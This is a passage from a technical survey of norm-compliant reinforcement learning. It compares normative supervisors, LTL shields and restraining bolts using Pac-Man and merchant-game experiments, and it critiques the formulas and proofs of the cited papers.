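2. Inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from behaviour to the reward that would explain it, infers a reward function. In this case it gave eating a ghost a large negative value.
3. The agent learns one policy from the inferred reward and another from the ordinary game score.
4. A third component, the orchestrator, learns which of the two policies should choose each move.

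The orchestrator learns from a weighted sum,

λ · (value under the inferred reward) + (1 − λ) · (value under the game score),

where each value includes the estimated future reward from the next state. At λ = 0 it always uses the score policy, and at λ = 1 always the constrained one. For moderate values, the orchestrator found a sensible division of labour. It used the constrained policy whenever a ghost was scared and the score policy the rest of the time, when Pac-Man had no opportunity to break the norm.

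However, Pac-Man's behavior changed abruptly with λ. He ate many ghosts at values up to 0.215 and almost none above 0.22, so a user who wanted to permit eating ghosts only rarely would have found hardly any suitable setting.

The 2021 and 2022 papers compare the supervisor with orchestration and report similar results. They cite an average score of 1,268.5 and 0.03 ghosts per game for orchestration, but both figures come from the constrained policy playing alone. The comparison therefore shows that the supervisor performs about as well as a policy trained to avoid ghosts, but not whether it performs as well as the orchestrated agent.

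With orchestration, nobody has to write the norm down or define what counts as eating. It can also take later consequences into account, since the weighted sum includes future reward. But an observer can see only which policy is in charge, not which norm ruled out a move. To protect only the blue ghost, the researchers would need new demonstrations and new training, whereas with the supervisor they would only have to remove one rule. The experiment also avoided the difficulty of learning from people, because the demonstrations came from an agent trained with a penalty of 1,000 points for each ghost it ate. This agent made random moves 3% of the time to imitate human error.

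### Permissions and broader prohibitions

The 2022 article tests norms that go beyond a single prohibition, including two norm bases with permissions that depend on what has already happened in the game. Under "all or nothing", Pac-Man must not eat ghosts, but once he has eaten one, he may eat any ghost for the rest of the game. Under "switch", once he has eaten a ghost, he may eat only ghosts of the same colour. To apply these norms, the supervisor stores a fact such as *violated(blue)* and uses a defeater to suspend the prohibition.

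Two other norm bases broaden the prohibition. The "cautious" one forbids Pac-Man to enter the cells with power pellets, so the ghosts never become scared. The "over-cautious" one forbids it to enter the whole region around each power pellet, so it cannot eat the food there either.

| Norms (1,000 games, hungry policy) | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts per game | Orange ghosts per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
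| vegan | 90.7% | 1,209.9 | 0.023 | 0.020 |
| vegetarian | 89.3% | 1,343.8 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| vegetarian, with "danger" norm | 90.1% | 1,361.1 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| all or nothing | 91.4% | 1,231.7 | 0.048 | 0.049 |
| switch | 90.6% | 1,215.8 | 0.025 | 0.043 |
| cautious | 13.9% | 28.4 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| over-cautious | 0% | −175.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Under "all or nothing", Pac-Man ate 97 ghosts but committed only 55 violations, because the norms permitted eating the other 42. Under "switch", he ate 68 ghosts and committed 57 violations. Counting eaten ghosts would have been misleading, but the supervisor's log showed which were violations and which were permitted.

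Neufeld and colleagues note that violations were more frequent than under the plain vegan norm. They suggest that the points for eating permitted ghosts affected the agent's learning and led it into situations where it could not avoid eating a forbidden one. This is plausible, but the difference between 43 eaten ghosts and 55 or 57 violations in 1,000 games is small enough to be chance.

The cautious and over-cautious agents never ate a ghost, but they rarely or never won. Over-cautious Pac-Man could not win because some of the food was in forbidden cells. Cautious Pac-Man could have won without the power pellets, so his losses must come from how the supervisor and the policy interact. The policy does not take the prohibition into account, so it may keep ranking the move towards a power pellet highest. When the supervisor removes that move, the next best is sometimes to stop, and Pac-Man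 then stands still until the situation changes or a ghost catches him. The forbidden cells also create new dead ends in which ghosts can trap him. An agent trained behind a shield can learn a detour around blocked cells, but this agent had finished training before the supervisor began enforcing the norm.

### Walking into positions where every move is wrong

The 43 ghosts Pac-Man ate under the vegan norm point to the design's main weakness, which is that the supervisor checks only the next action. No norm forbids entering a corridor with a scared ghost at each end, so the supervisor allows it, but a few steps later Pac-Man has no compliant action left.

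Neufeld and colleagues prove that Pac-Man can be forced to violate the vegan norm only in a corridor or corner with ghosts on both sides, or in a dead end with a ghost in front of him. At a junction with three or more exits, two ghosts cannot block every way out. This assumes that one ghost cannot threaten two exits at once, which is true if the corridors are one cell wide. Almost all the recorded violations were of the corridor type. The dead-end type occurred once in 2,000 games.

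Neufeld gives an example with higher stakes. A self-driving car plans a route along a private road it may not use. The supervisor detects this only when the car arrives, and makes it turn round. If the street leading there is one-way, turning round is also illegal, so the supervisor can only select one of two violations. A shield computed from a winning region would have stopped the car from entering the one-way street, but it needs a model of the roads ahead, whereas the supervisor needs only the current state and basic knowledge of what each action does.

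The researchers dealt with some of these positions by hand. Whenever the supervisor finds no compliant action, it saves a report with the positions of all the characters and the possible actions. The researchers used the 2021 games to identify four places in the maze where vegetarian Pac-Man might be unable to comply, then added the "danger" norm, which forbids him to enter these places when a ghost is near.

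One problem they found was a quirk of the game. If Pac-Man and a ghost enter a power pellet's cell at the same moment, the game makes the ghost scared before it determines who eats whom, so Pac-Man eats the ghost. Because the ghost was not scared when Pac-Man chose his move, the supervisor detected no violation and saved no report. Its records therefore cover only violations it can detect in advance.

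The tests provide little evidence that the danger norm helps. In 2021, the agent ate one blue ghost in 100 games without the norm and none with it. In 2022, the better-trained agent ate no blue ghosts in 1,000 games even without the norm. The agent won about as many games with the norm as without it. Writing such norms by hand is feasible for four places in a maze, but a road network would have far too many such places. Neufeld and colleagues concede that designers may not always be able to find suitable rules and that a method for planning ahead would be desirable.

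Results from Pac-Man's large maze also understate how much the supervisor can hurt the agent's performance. In a miniature version with one ghost, Neufeld found that the vegan norm reduced the share of games won from 68.5% to 46.6% and the average score from 442 to 25. The agent ate no ghosts, but in the small maze it had few safe alternatives when the supervisor removed its preferred move.

### Readable reasons and replaceable norms

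The design's main advantage over a trained penalty is that an observer can follow the reasons for a decision. Neufeld demonstrates this with a norm base that forbids eating ghosts only indirectly. It requires Pac-Man to be benevolent. Eating a person counts as not being benevolent, and eating a ghost counts as eating a person. Pac-Man behaves as he does under the vegan norm, but the prover's rules now connect each blocked move to the duty of benevolence. Someone who disagrees with the result can identify the premise to reject, such as the claim that ghosts are persons.

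The norms are also independent of the policy. All the 2021 tests with the hungry policy used the same trained agent, and only the rules changed. This independence is useful where norms change often or differ between places, as traffic laws do.

However, a readable rule can still be wrong, and translating it into logic requires care. The 2021 version of the supervisor recognises a violation only if the prover can derive that the action itself is prohibited. Suppose Pac-Man has a duty to leave a corridor, and moving north or south counts as leaving it. The supervisor should permit either move and block "stop". But nothing in the theory forbids stopping, so the supervisor permits that too. If the designer adds a rule that makes each way of leaving obligatory, Pac-Man has to move north and south at once, which is impossible. Neufeld's second version handles this case correctly because it checks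 whether each possible action would fulfil the duty. It is slower because it has to run the prover for every one of these actions at every step.

Both versions consult the prover for as long as the agent runs, and the computation required grows with the number of norms and facts. Neufeld and colleagues expect the supervisor to suit applications where transparency and oversight matter more than speed. Neither version teaches the agent to plan around its norms. The agent can learn to do so only if the norms influence its training, and *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) uses the supervisor for this purpose.

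## A travelling merchant: translating norms into temporal logic

A shield avoids the supervisor's two main weaknesses, its limited lookahead and its constant use of a theorem prover, but it needs a specification in temporal logic. If a program could translate a norm base into LTL, an ordinary shield could enforce the norms, but logicians disagree about whether LTL can represent norms at all.

### A privacy act in temporal logic

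Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, tests LTL on a fictional privacy act modelled on Australian law. It has three sections:

1. Nobody may collect personal information without a court order.
2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it makes up for the illegal collection.
3. Nobody may collect medical information unless they are permitted to collect personal information.

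Suppose a company without a court order collects both kinds of information and then destroys the personal information unread. Section 2 excuses the collection of the personal information. But the company never had permission to collect it, so it also broke section 3, and nothing excuses that. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges, and all agreed.

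The translation uses "always" (*G*) for prohibitions and "eventually" (*F*) for permissions. A weak permission is only the absence of a prohibition, so if "collecting is forbidden" becomes *G ¬collect*, then "collecting is permitted" must become *¬G ¬collect*, which is equivalent to *F collect*.

This causes trouble as soon as someone breaks a rule. The obvious formula for section 2 begins "if personal information is never collected, and it is collected now, then …". That condition is a contradiction, so the formula never applies. Governatori therefore defines a special operator for compensation, which is satisfied if the offence never happens or if the remedy accompanies or follows it. Section 3 becomes two formulas:

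- *G ¬personal → G ¬medical*, for "if collecting personal information is forbidden, so is collecting medical information";
- *F personal → F medical*, for "if the first is permitted, so is the second".

The company's trace satisfies all the formulas. The company broke the prohibition on collecting personal information, so *G ¬personal* is false and the first formula no longer restricts the collection of medical information.

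Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, replied that the example discredits only this translation, since "permitted" does not mean "will eventually happen". They use LTL to describe the traces that comply with the act:

| Kind of trace | Formula |
|---|---|
| fully compliant | *G(order ∨ (¬personal ∧ ¬medical))* |
| weakly compliant | *F(¬order ∧ personal) ∧ G((¬order ∧ personal) → F destroyed) ∧ G(¬order → ¬medical)* |
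| violating | *F(¬order ∧ (medical ∨ (personal ∧ ¬F destroyed)))* |

Every trace satisfies exactly one of the three formulas, and the company's trace satisfies the last.

A shield for safety requirements could enforce the first formula but not the second, because the company can always claim that it will destroy the data later. Alechina and colleagues remark that a real law would set a time limit. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2018) make the same point in *Norm Specification and Verification in Multi-Agent Systems* and show how to express such limits. An agent violates an obligation with a deadline if the deadline arrives and the agent has not fulfilled the obligation since it came into force. Whether this has happened depends only on the past, so these obligations are safety requirements.

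Governatori had anticipated the reply. He conceded that one could work out which traces break the act and describe the others in LTL, but he called this useless because people would have to do all the legal reasoning first. The two sides therefore agree that LTL can describe lawful behaviour, but disagree about whether such a description represents the norms.

### No formula can stand for an obligation

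In 2022, Neufeld and colleagues proved that one kind of representation is impossible. They asked whether an LTL formula could stand for an obligation and also be true of exactly the traces that comply with it. A cyclist's duty to wear a helmet shows why not:

1. Suppose φ stands for "when cycling, a helmet is obligatory" and is true of exactly the compliant traces.
2. Anna always wears her helmet. Her trace complies, so φ is true of it.
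3. The negation ¬φ then stands for "when cycling, a helmet is not obligatory", which is a permission.
4. Nobody can violate a permission, so Anna's trace complies with it too, and ¬φ is true of her trace.
5. No trace can satisfy both φ and ¬φ.

The theorem assumes that some trace complies with some obligation, which is harmless, since someone who never cycles complies with the helmet rule. The fourth step of the proof needs a stronger assumption, that truth and compliance are also equivalent for permissions. The claim that Neufeld and colleagues set out to refute equates them only for obligations, and without the extra assumption there is no contradiction. For example, *G(cycling → helmet)* is true of exactly the compliant traces, and its negation means that someone cycled without a helmet, not that helmets are optional.

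The proof shows that truth and compliance are different, because a trace can comply with two norms that cannot both be in force. It does not reveal a kind of behaviour that LTL fails to describe, since it works for any logic in which a formula and its negation cannot both be true.

One way around the theorem is to express the norm and compliance with it in separate formulas. *Norm Specification and Verification in Multi-Agent Systems* describes an old idea from deontic logic, that "p is obligatory" can be read as "not-p necessarily implies a violation". With an extra label *viol*, the helmet rule becomes *G((cycling ∧ ¬helmet) → viol)*. This formula can be true whether or not the cyclist complies, and *G ¬viol* expresses compliance. But someone still has to attach the label to the right states, which again requires reasoning about the norms.

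### Compliance specifications

Neufeld and colleagues settle for a compliance specification, the kind of formula that Alechina and colleagues wrote by hand. It is an LTL formula that is true of exactly the traces that violate no norm. For a single obligation O(p | q), it is *G(q → p)*.

Exceptions and priorities have to go into the conditions of each formula, because LTL has no way to let one rule override another. If ambulances with their sirens on may pass a red light, the prohibition becomes *G((red ∧ ¬siren) → ¬pass)*. If one norm requires p when q is true and a weaker norm forbids p when r is true, the weaker norm's formula must apply only when r is true and q is false.

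This is easy for two or three norms, but for a whole traffic code the designer would have to find every exception to every rule, including those that arise through constitutive norms. Neufeld and colleagues automate this work with SPINdle, the theorem prover that the supervisor also uses. That answers Governatori's practical objection, since people only have to write down the norms and a program works out which behaviour they allow.

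### Asking the prover about every set of labels

The first of their two algorithms looks for bad states. For every possible set of labels, it has the prover assume that the labels in the set are true and all others are false. The set is bad if the prover can derive that something is obligatory but cannot derive that it is true.

Neufeld illustrates this with two norms. If a room is empty, electricity should be saved, and having the lights off counts as saving electricity. With the labels *on* and *empty*, there are four sets to check:

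| Labels | Saving is obligatory | Saving is derivable | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | no | yes | acceptable |
| *empty* | yes | yes | acceptable |
| *on* | no | no | acceptable |
| *on*, *empty* | yes | no | bad |

The resulting specification, *G ¬(on ∧ empty)*, no longer refers to saving electricity because the prover has already applied the constitutive norm. All specifications of this form are safety requirements, so a shield can enforce them.

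Neufeld and colleagues prove that the algorithm always yields a compliance specification, but their general formula mistakenly omits the negations of the labels absent from a bad set. Suppose the labels are *red*, *siren* and *passing*, and the set with only *red* and *passing* is bad, while the set with all three is acceptable. The printed formula gives *G ¬(red ∧ passing)*, which also forbids the ambulance from passing a red light with its siren on. Including the negated label gives the correct formula, *G ¬(red ∧ passing ∧ ¬siren)*, and the proof works with this correction.

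The test case in the 2022 paper is a small game in which a merchant crosses a forest to reach a market. Some cells contain trees or rocks. The merchant can extract wood or ore from them and then pick it up. In dangerous cells, bandits attack. The merchant can end the attack by fighting or by handing over everything it carries, but attempts to escape always fail. It has eight actions: four moves, fighting, extracting, picking up and unloading. It is not allowed to return to the cell it has just left. It earns a reward for each extraction, for each item it picks up, and for delivering goods to the market.

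A state in this game can have up to 29 labels. Twenty-five of them record whether there is a tree, wood, a rock, ore or danger in the merchant's own cell and in each of the four neighbouring cells. Two record whether the merchant is carrying wood or ore, one whether it is under attack, and one whether it has just collected the resource in its cell. The algorithm would have to check 2²⁹ sets of labels, or about 537 million. At 1.1 milliseconds per query, SPINdle's average for the vegan Pac-Man, this would take almost a week. Many of these queries would be pointless, because each cell can contain only one resource.

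The program has to do this only once, before training. Neufeld also points out that it can ignore labels that do not occur in the norms. The merchant's norms about trees involve only three labels, which leaves eight sets. A traffic code would involve many more, so the saving would be smaller.

### Turning actions into state changes

Many norms concern actions, which the labels of a state do not record. A car must stop at a red light, but "stop" is not a label, so the first algorithm would classify every state with a red light as bad. It would also classify driving as acceptable and miss the rule against drinking while driving.

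The second algorithm therefore describes each action by a condition that is true before it and one that is true after it. "Stop" becomes a change from *driving* to *¬driving*, and "drink" a change from *sober* to *¬sober*. For every set of labels and every action, the program adds the fact that the agent performs the action and runs the prover again. There are two cases in which it adds a formula:

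- If the set was bad but the action fulfils all obligations, the action becomes mandatory. The program removes the set from the list of bad ones and adds, for example, *G(red → (driving ∧ X ¬driving))*.
- If the set was acceptable but the action violates an obligation, the action becomes prohibited. The program adds, for example, *G(driving → ¬(sober ∧ X ¬sober))*.

Both examples come from Neufeld's dissertation, and neither is quite right. The first formula requires the car to be driving whenever the light is red, so a car that has stopped at a red light and is still waiting one step later violates it. *G((red ∧ driving) → X ¬driving)* would avoid this. The second formula lets a driver who is no longer sober keep drinking. If two actions would each fulfil an obligation, the algorithm also wrongly makes the first one it tests mandatory, which rules out the other.

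Some actions can't be reliably described as a change of state. Neufeld's example is the duty to sound the horn when an oncoming driver swerves into your lane. If the program translates "sound the horn" as a change from *swerving* to *¬swerving*, a driver who honks without effect counts as not complying, and a driver who does nothing counts as complying if the other car corrects its course. For a translation to be reliable, no two actions may share the same pair of before and after conditions, and both conditions must hold every time the agent performs the action.

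Neufeld considers adding labels for actions but notes that the learning method would then have to support them. The water tank's safety automaton already takes actions as input, and a similar automaton could treat "extract" as an error whenever the merchant is at a tree and already carries wood. The difficulty comes from specifications that refer only to states, so a designer could avoid it this way.

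### The environmentally friendly merchant

The synthesis program produced formulas for the merchant, but Neufeld and colleagues did not run them as shields because the shielding tool, Tempest, was still under development. For each formula, they instead selected by hand the best path that satisfied it and compared it with the path of a merchant they ran under the normative supervisor. The game has a single map and no randomness, so each comparison involves only two paths. It can show whether a formula permits the right behaviour, but not how an agent would learn under the resulting shield.

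The first norm base requires the merchant to be environmentally friendly. Deforestation counts as not being environmentally friendly, and picking up wood counts as deforestation. As an exception, the merchant may pick up wood if it is not carrying any. A merchant that complies and otherwise maximises its reward should arrive at the market with exactly one piece of wood.

The program describes "pick up" as a change from *at_wood* to *at_collected* and produces

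*G((at_wood ∧ has_wood) → ¬(at_wood ∧ X at_collected))*.

This rules out picking up a second piece of wood. The best path that satisfies the formula matched the path under the supervisor. On both, the merchant kept cutting down trees and left the wood on the ground, because it earns a reward for extraction alone. Cutting down trees did not yet count as deforestation, so the gap was in the norms, not the translation.

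Neufeld and colleagues closed the gap with two further norms. Extracting wood from a tree now counts as deforestation, and if the merchant is permitted to pick up wood, it is also permitted to extract it. The second norm makes one permission depend on another, just as section 3 of Governatori's privacy act does. The translation handles it without difficulty, because the prover works out the permissions before any formula is written. The program adds one more formula:

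*G((at_tree ∧ has_wood) → ¬(at_tree ∧ X at_wood))*.

The hand-picked path again matched the supervisor's, and the merchant cut down only one tree. Neither the norms nor the formulas require it to stop at one. A merchant that leaves the wood on the ground still carries none, so it may cut down more trees and pick up only the last piece. Since every extraction earns a reward, this path could have a higher total.

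The new formula can also forbid too much. Suppose wood already lies in a cell next to a tree. If the merchant carries wood and walks from the tree to that cell, its state changes from *at_tree* to *at_wood*, as if it had cut down the tree. A shield would block the step, although no norm forbids it. The map contains no such pair of cells, so the comparison did not expose the problem.

Translation also removes the reasons for a rule. The formulas mention trees and wood but not deforestation or the environment, so an observer could not trace a blocked action back to the duty behind it, as they could with the supervisor. Neufeld counts this as a loss of transparency. The designer also has to rerun both algorithms and compute a new shield whenever a norm changes.

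### The pacifist merchant

The second norm base has a contrary-to-duty obligation. The merchant must not enter dangerous areas, but if it is in one, it must negotiate. Unloading its goods for the bandits counts as negotiating. Once the merchant leaves the area around its home, it cannot avoid the first of the map's two dangerous areas, but it can go around the second if it gives up a more rewarding route.

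The program produces four formulas from the full norm base, one for each combination of goods the merchant might carry in a dangerous area. Together they are equivalent to *G ¬at_danger*. The merchant then cannot leave home, because every route out passes through a dangerous area.

Neufeld and colleagues then tried weak compliance, which excuses entering a dangerous area if the merchant negotiates there. They removed the prohibition on entering dangerous areas and ran the program again. The new formulas amount to

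*G(at_danger → (¬empty ∧ X empty))*,

where *empty* means that the merchant carries nothing. Now it has to unload when it meets bandits, but nothing discourages it from meeting them. (Like the formula for the red light, this one also requires the starting condition of the action, so a merchant that enters a dangerous area with nothing to unload violates it.)

| Control | First dangerous area | Second dangerous area |
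|---|---|---|
| full compliance formula | never reached | never reached |
| weak compliance formula | entered | entered |
| normative supervisor | entered, goods unloaded | avoided |

Only the supervisor produced the behaviour that Neufeld and colleagues wanted. The supervised merchant collected ore, gave it to the bandits in the first dangerous area, took the safe route from there and gathered wood on the way to the market.

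### Two propositions about contrary-to-duty obligations

These failures do not depend on the map. Let O₁ be a primary obligation and O₂ its contrary-to-duty obligation. Neufeld and colleagues prove two propositions, which assume that the two obligations do not conflict with other norms:

- **Under full compliance, O₂ makes no difference.** A trace that complies with O₁ never triggers O₂, so removing O₂ leaves the same set of compliant traces.
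- **Under weak compliance, O₁ makes no difference.** Fulfilling O₂ excuses every violation of O₁, so a trace complies weakly with both obligations exactly when it complies weakly with O₂ alone. This also requires that no other norm depends on O₁ being in force, and that O₂ has no contrary-to-duty obligation of its own.

In the gentle murder example, full compliance forbids all murders, which makes the duty to be gentle redundant. Weak compliance permits any number of murders as long as they are gentle.

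Weak compliance is appropriate for compensatory cases such as section 2 of the privacy act, but in sub-ideal cases it turns a prohibition into a conditional permission. Hatschka and colleagues describe the same error with a rule that forbids fences around holiday cottages but requires any fence that does exist to be white. Reading this as "there may be a fence if it is white" loses part of the original rule, because a white fence is better than a red one but still undesirable.

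The pacifist merchant needs a rule between the two, such as "enter a dangerous area only if you cannot avoid it". No LTL formula over the merchant's labels can express this directly, because LTL describes one trace at a time, and whether the merchant could have avoided the danger depends on the other traces open to it. Two merchants with identically labelled histories might enter a dangerous area when only one of them had another way to go. Branching-time logics such as CTL\*, which *Norm Specification and Verification in Multi-Agent Systems* also covers, can refer to alternative continuations, but the shields described so far use specifications written in linear-time logic.

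Even with a suitable logic, the designer would have to decide what "cannot avoid" means. A merchant that stays at home avoids all danger, so entering the first dangerous area is unavoidable only if the merchant is trying to reach the market. The supervisor works here without an answer to this question because it does not look ahead. It lets the merchant leave home because the first steps break no norm, and by the time the merchant is next to the danger, it has no other way to go. The same failure to look ahead led Pac-Man into corridors with a ghost at each end. A shield that looked ahead would keep the merchant at home, and the norms alone do not determine whether it should stay or go.

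Neufeld and colleagues suggest learning with several objectives, so that an agent pursues full compliance where it can and falls back on weak compliance where full compliance is unlikely. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) avoids the translation by stating obligations directly in a deontic logic of agency and deriving them from a utility separate from the task reward. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) keeps temporal logic but uses it to describe violations. The agent is penalised for each one, so two violations are worse than one.

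## Punishing norm violations during training instead of blocking them

Penalties can teach an agent to account for its norms when planning, but the designer must first decide which actions to penalize and by how much. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* uses the normative supervisor to select the actions to penalize.

### The supervisor as a judge

During training the agent acts freely. For each action, the theorem prover checks whether the norms forbid it in the current state, and if they do, the agent receives a fixed penalty. The agent keeps separate Q-values for the task and for the penalties, and it can combine them in two ways:

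- **Weighted sum.** The agent picks the action with the highest Q_task + w · Q_norm, where w is a positive weight.
- **Strict priority.** The agent keeps only the actions with the highest Q_norm and picks the one with the highest Q_task among them.

Neufeld proves that the size of the penalty does not affect which policies comply best. Doubling it doubles every policy's expected total penalty, so the ranking stays the same. Under strict priority, the designer can therefore use a penalty of any size. In a weighted sum, only the product of weight and penalty matters, so the designer still has to find a large enough weight w.

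The first test used the miniature Pac-Man maze with one ghost. The agents trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000 test games. Both ways of combining the Q-values led to the same policy.

| Agent | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| trained without norms | 68.5% | 441.7 | 0.851 |
| trained without norms, supervised in the test | 46.6% | 25.2 | 0 |
| trained with penalties | 82.0% | 433.7 | 0.142 |
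| trained with penalties, supervised in the test | 86.3% | 448.2 | 0.001 |

The penalties removed five sixths of the violations while barely lowering the score. But the supervised agents ate practically no ghosts in the same maze, so the remaining violations were avoidable and training had not reached the best policy. Combining penalties with the supervisor worked best, because the agent learned to plan around the norm and the supervisor blocked the violations it would still have committed.

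In the full-size maze, the agent estimated its Q-values from a few features of the game. Over 1,000 games, it ate 34 ghosts after training with penalties, 43 under supervision alone, and 21 with both. The difference between 34 and 43 could be due to chance, but the combination did clearly better than supervision alone. Under strict priority, Pac-Man never left his starting position, because he could not violate any norms there.

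A penalty also works only if the agent can perceive the distinctions the norm makes. When Neufeld added a permission to eat the blue ghost, the agent still avoided both ghosts because its features counted nearby ghosts regardless of colour. With a separate feature for each colour, it ate 0.81 blue ghosts and 0.02 orange ones per game.

### Counting violations

A fixed penalty is the same however serious the violation. Once the pacifist merchant enters a dangerous area, every action breaks a norm and receives the same penalty, so the trained merchant fought the bandits instead of unloading its goods.

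Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, therefore adds a count of the norms that each action breaks. The agent chooses in three steps:

1. It keeps the actions with the highest Q_norm.
2. Among these, it keeps the actions that break the fewest norms now.
3. Among these, it picks the action with the highest Q_task.

In a dangerous area, fighting breaks two norms and unloading breaks one. When the number of violations was counted, the merchant unloaded in the first dangerous area, which it could not avoid, and stayed out of the second.

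Neufeld proves that this policy minimises the expected discounted number of steps at which the agent breaks at least one norm. The paper's conclusion calls this the number of violations, which is not quite the same. The policy favours breaking five norms in one step over breaking one norm in each of two steps at about the same time, because the number of norms broken at a step matters only between actions with equal Q_norm. In a highly random environment, learned Q-values are rarely exactly equal, so this number may have no effect.

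The policy looks ahead. On a map with four dangerous areas, the merchant could either enter the second or avoid it and have to pass through two others later. It entered the second and unloaded there, which kept violations down. The supervisor alone would have steered it away from the second area and into the other two.

Neufeld computes the count in advance for every combination of relevant labels and actions, so that the prover doesn't have to run at every training step. For the merchant, this took about half a second and cut the time for 3,000 training episodes from 4.5 seconds to 0.02. However, the number of combinations doubles with each label added to the norms. The prover also cannot handle obligations that extend over time, such as reaching the market before sunset.

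### Restraining bolts

Temporal logic can express such obligations, and *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019) shows how to connect it to rewards. A restraining bolt, named after the device in *Star Wars* that makes droids obey, is a set of LTLf formulas, each with a reward. A program translates each formula into an automaton, and the agent receives the formula's reward whenever the automaton accepts the trace so far.

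Whether an action earns this reward can depend on what happened earlier, so the agent needs to see the states of the automata, just as an agent behind a shield needs to see the shield's state. In the extended MDP, a state is a tuple (q₁, …, qₙ, s), and the reward for action a is

R′ = R(s, a) + Σ rᵢ,

where the sum runs over the formulas whose automata accept at this step. Ordinary Q-learning works on this MDP, and nobody has to supply a model of the environment.

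The bolt may use sensors that the agent lacks. In one experiment, a service robot at a party had the locations of the guests, drinks and snacks, but no memory of whom it had served and no information about anyone's age. The bolt required exactly one drink and one snack for each guest, and no alcohol for minors. The robot learned to comply after about a minute of simulation. In another experiment, two agents, one that could only move its paddle and one that could also shoot, learned under the same bolt to clear the bricks in the game Breakout column by column from left to right.

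De Giacomo and colleagues prove that an agent can learn the best policy for such a bolt without seeing the bolt's sensor data. The proof has a gap because it assumes that the hidden data don't affect what happens next, given what the agent can see. The guests in the experiment sat in fixed places, so the robot could learn where not to bring alcohol. If they changed seats before every party, the robot couldn't work out where the minors were from what it could see. The later work on norms avoids this problem because its labels depend only on the state and action, both of which the agent knows.

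Unlike Alshiekh and colleagues' shields, a bolt does not guarantee that the agent satisfies the formulas during or after training. As De Giacomo and colleagues note, the designer may write a formula the agent cannot satisfy.

### Why rewarding compliance makes an agent stall

The 2019 formulas mostly described tasks, and a run ended once the agent had satisfied them. But an agent complies with a conditional norm whenever the norm's condition is false. Robohub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025) gives the example of a car that must stop when pedestrians are at a crossing. A car rewarded for compliance earns reward at every moment without pedestrians, and may learn to prolong its journey.

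Neufeld and colleagues show in their 2024 paper that no choice of reward may solve this. A merchant starts in a dangerous area. It earns 50 points for each resource it extracts and 100 for each one it delivers to the market. The norm *G(at_tree → ¬extract)* forbids cutting wood, and the merchant earns r points for every step at which it has complied. Three policies matter:

- **Ore only.** The merchant leaves the dangerous area, extracts ore from a rock, and reaches the market after ten steps without touching the tree.
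- **Ore and wood.** It takes the same route but also cuts wood, and forgoes r once.
- **Stalling.** It stays with the bandits and makes 15 futile attempts to escape, after which the run ends with a penalty of 50. It collects r at each of the 15 steps.

The discount factor γ is 0.9. "Ore only" is better than "ore and wood" if r outweighs the extra income from the wood:

r > 50 + 100γ⁶ ≈ 103.14.

"Ore only" is better than stalling if the income from the ore outweighs five more steps of reward for compliance:

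r < (50 + 100γ⁸ + 50γ¹³) / (γ⁸(1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴)) ≈ 59.99.

No reward value satisfies both conditions. With a reward below about 73.6, the merchant cuts wood, and with a higher one it stalls. Changing the discount factor γ might help, but the designer may already have tuned it for the task.

Penalizing each violation removes the conflict. The table gives the value of each policy when the merchant earns 50 points for every compliant step, earns 110 points for every compliant step, or loses 110 points for cutting wood.

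| Policy | Reward of 50 | Reward of 110 | Penalty of 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ore only | 401.0 | 791.8 | 75.4 |
| ore and wood | 435.9 | 787.3 | 70.9 |
| stalling | 386.8 | 863.2 | −10.3 |

The penalty must still exceed 103.14 to outweigh the income from the wood, but it no longer has an upper limit because the merchant earns nothing by stalling.

### Violation specifications

Normative restraining bolts punish an agent for violating norms during training instead of blocking the violations. They pair each norm with a violation specification and a penalty. The specification is a formula that becomes true when the agent breaks the norm. In 1958, the logician Alan Ross Anderson proposed that a sanction follows every breach of an obligation, and the penalty is a numerical version of that sanction.

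| Kind of obligation | Example | Violation specification |
|---|---|---|
| at a single moment | do not cut wood | *F(at_tree ∧ extract)* |
| maintenance, until a deadline | wear a helmet from the start of the ride to its end | *F(start ∧ (¬end U ¬helmet))* |
| achievement, before a deadline | after leaving home, reach the market before sunset | *F(at_home ∧ (¬at_market U sundown))* |

The automata read the agent's actions as well as the state labels, so a formula can refer to the action *extract* directly instead of describing it as a change of state.

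An "eventually" formula stays true once it has become true. Without a correction, the agent would be penalized at every step after its first violation, whatever it did, and would have no reason to avoid another. The automaton therefore resets after each violation. For a norm about a single moment or an achievement, it returns to its initial state. For a maintenance obligation, it returns to the state just before the violation, because the obligation is still in force. For example, a cyclist without a helmet is penalized at every step of the ride until he puts one on.

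An exception is a formula with a positive reward that cancels the penalty. To allow the merchant to cut wood when it carries none, the designer combines a penalty of 100 for *F(at_tree ∧ extract)* with a reward of 100 for *F(at_tree ∧ extract ∧ ¬has_wood)*. Under this bolt, the merchant cut wood exactly once. The reward brings no net gain because every action that earns it also triggers the penalty. However, if someone deleted the prohibition but forgot to delete the exception, the bolt would reward the merchant for cutting down trees.

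### Two penalties for the pacifist merchant

The translation into LTL could not capture the pacifist merchant's two norms in a single formula, but a bolt can give each norm its own penalty. Neufeld and colleagues set a penalty of 5 for entering a dangerous area and another 120 for failing to unload during an attack. The merchant therefore receives no penalty if it stays out, a penalty of 5 and the loss of its goods if it enters and unloads, and a penalty of 125 if it enters and fights. It unloaded in the first dangerous area and took the less profitable route around the second. Without the resets, the first violation would have made the penalty permanent, and the merchant would have entered the second area as well.

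In this test, the environment forced the merchant to keep moving towards the market. The bolt does not determine whether the merchant should leave home. In a later test without forced movement, a merchant whose only norm was to avoid dangerous areas circled near its home until time ran out. The designer's rules for the game thus determined which violations counted as unavoidable.

The penalties of 5 and 120 came from trial and error, which becomes difficult when norms interact. If the penalty for entering dangerous areas is too small, the merchant can still take the profitable route through them, but a penalty that is too large might outweigh another norm that requires the merchant to enter them.

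### Computing the penalties

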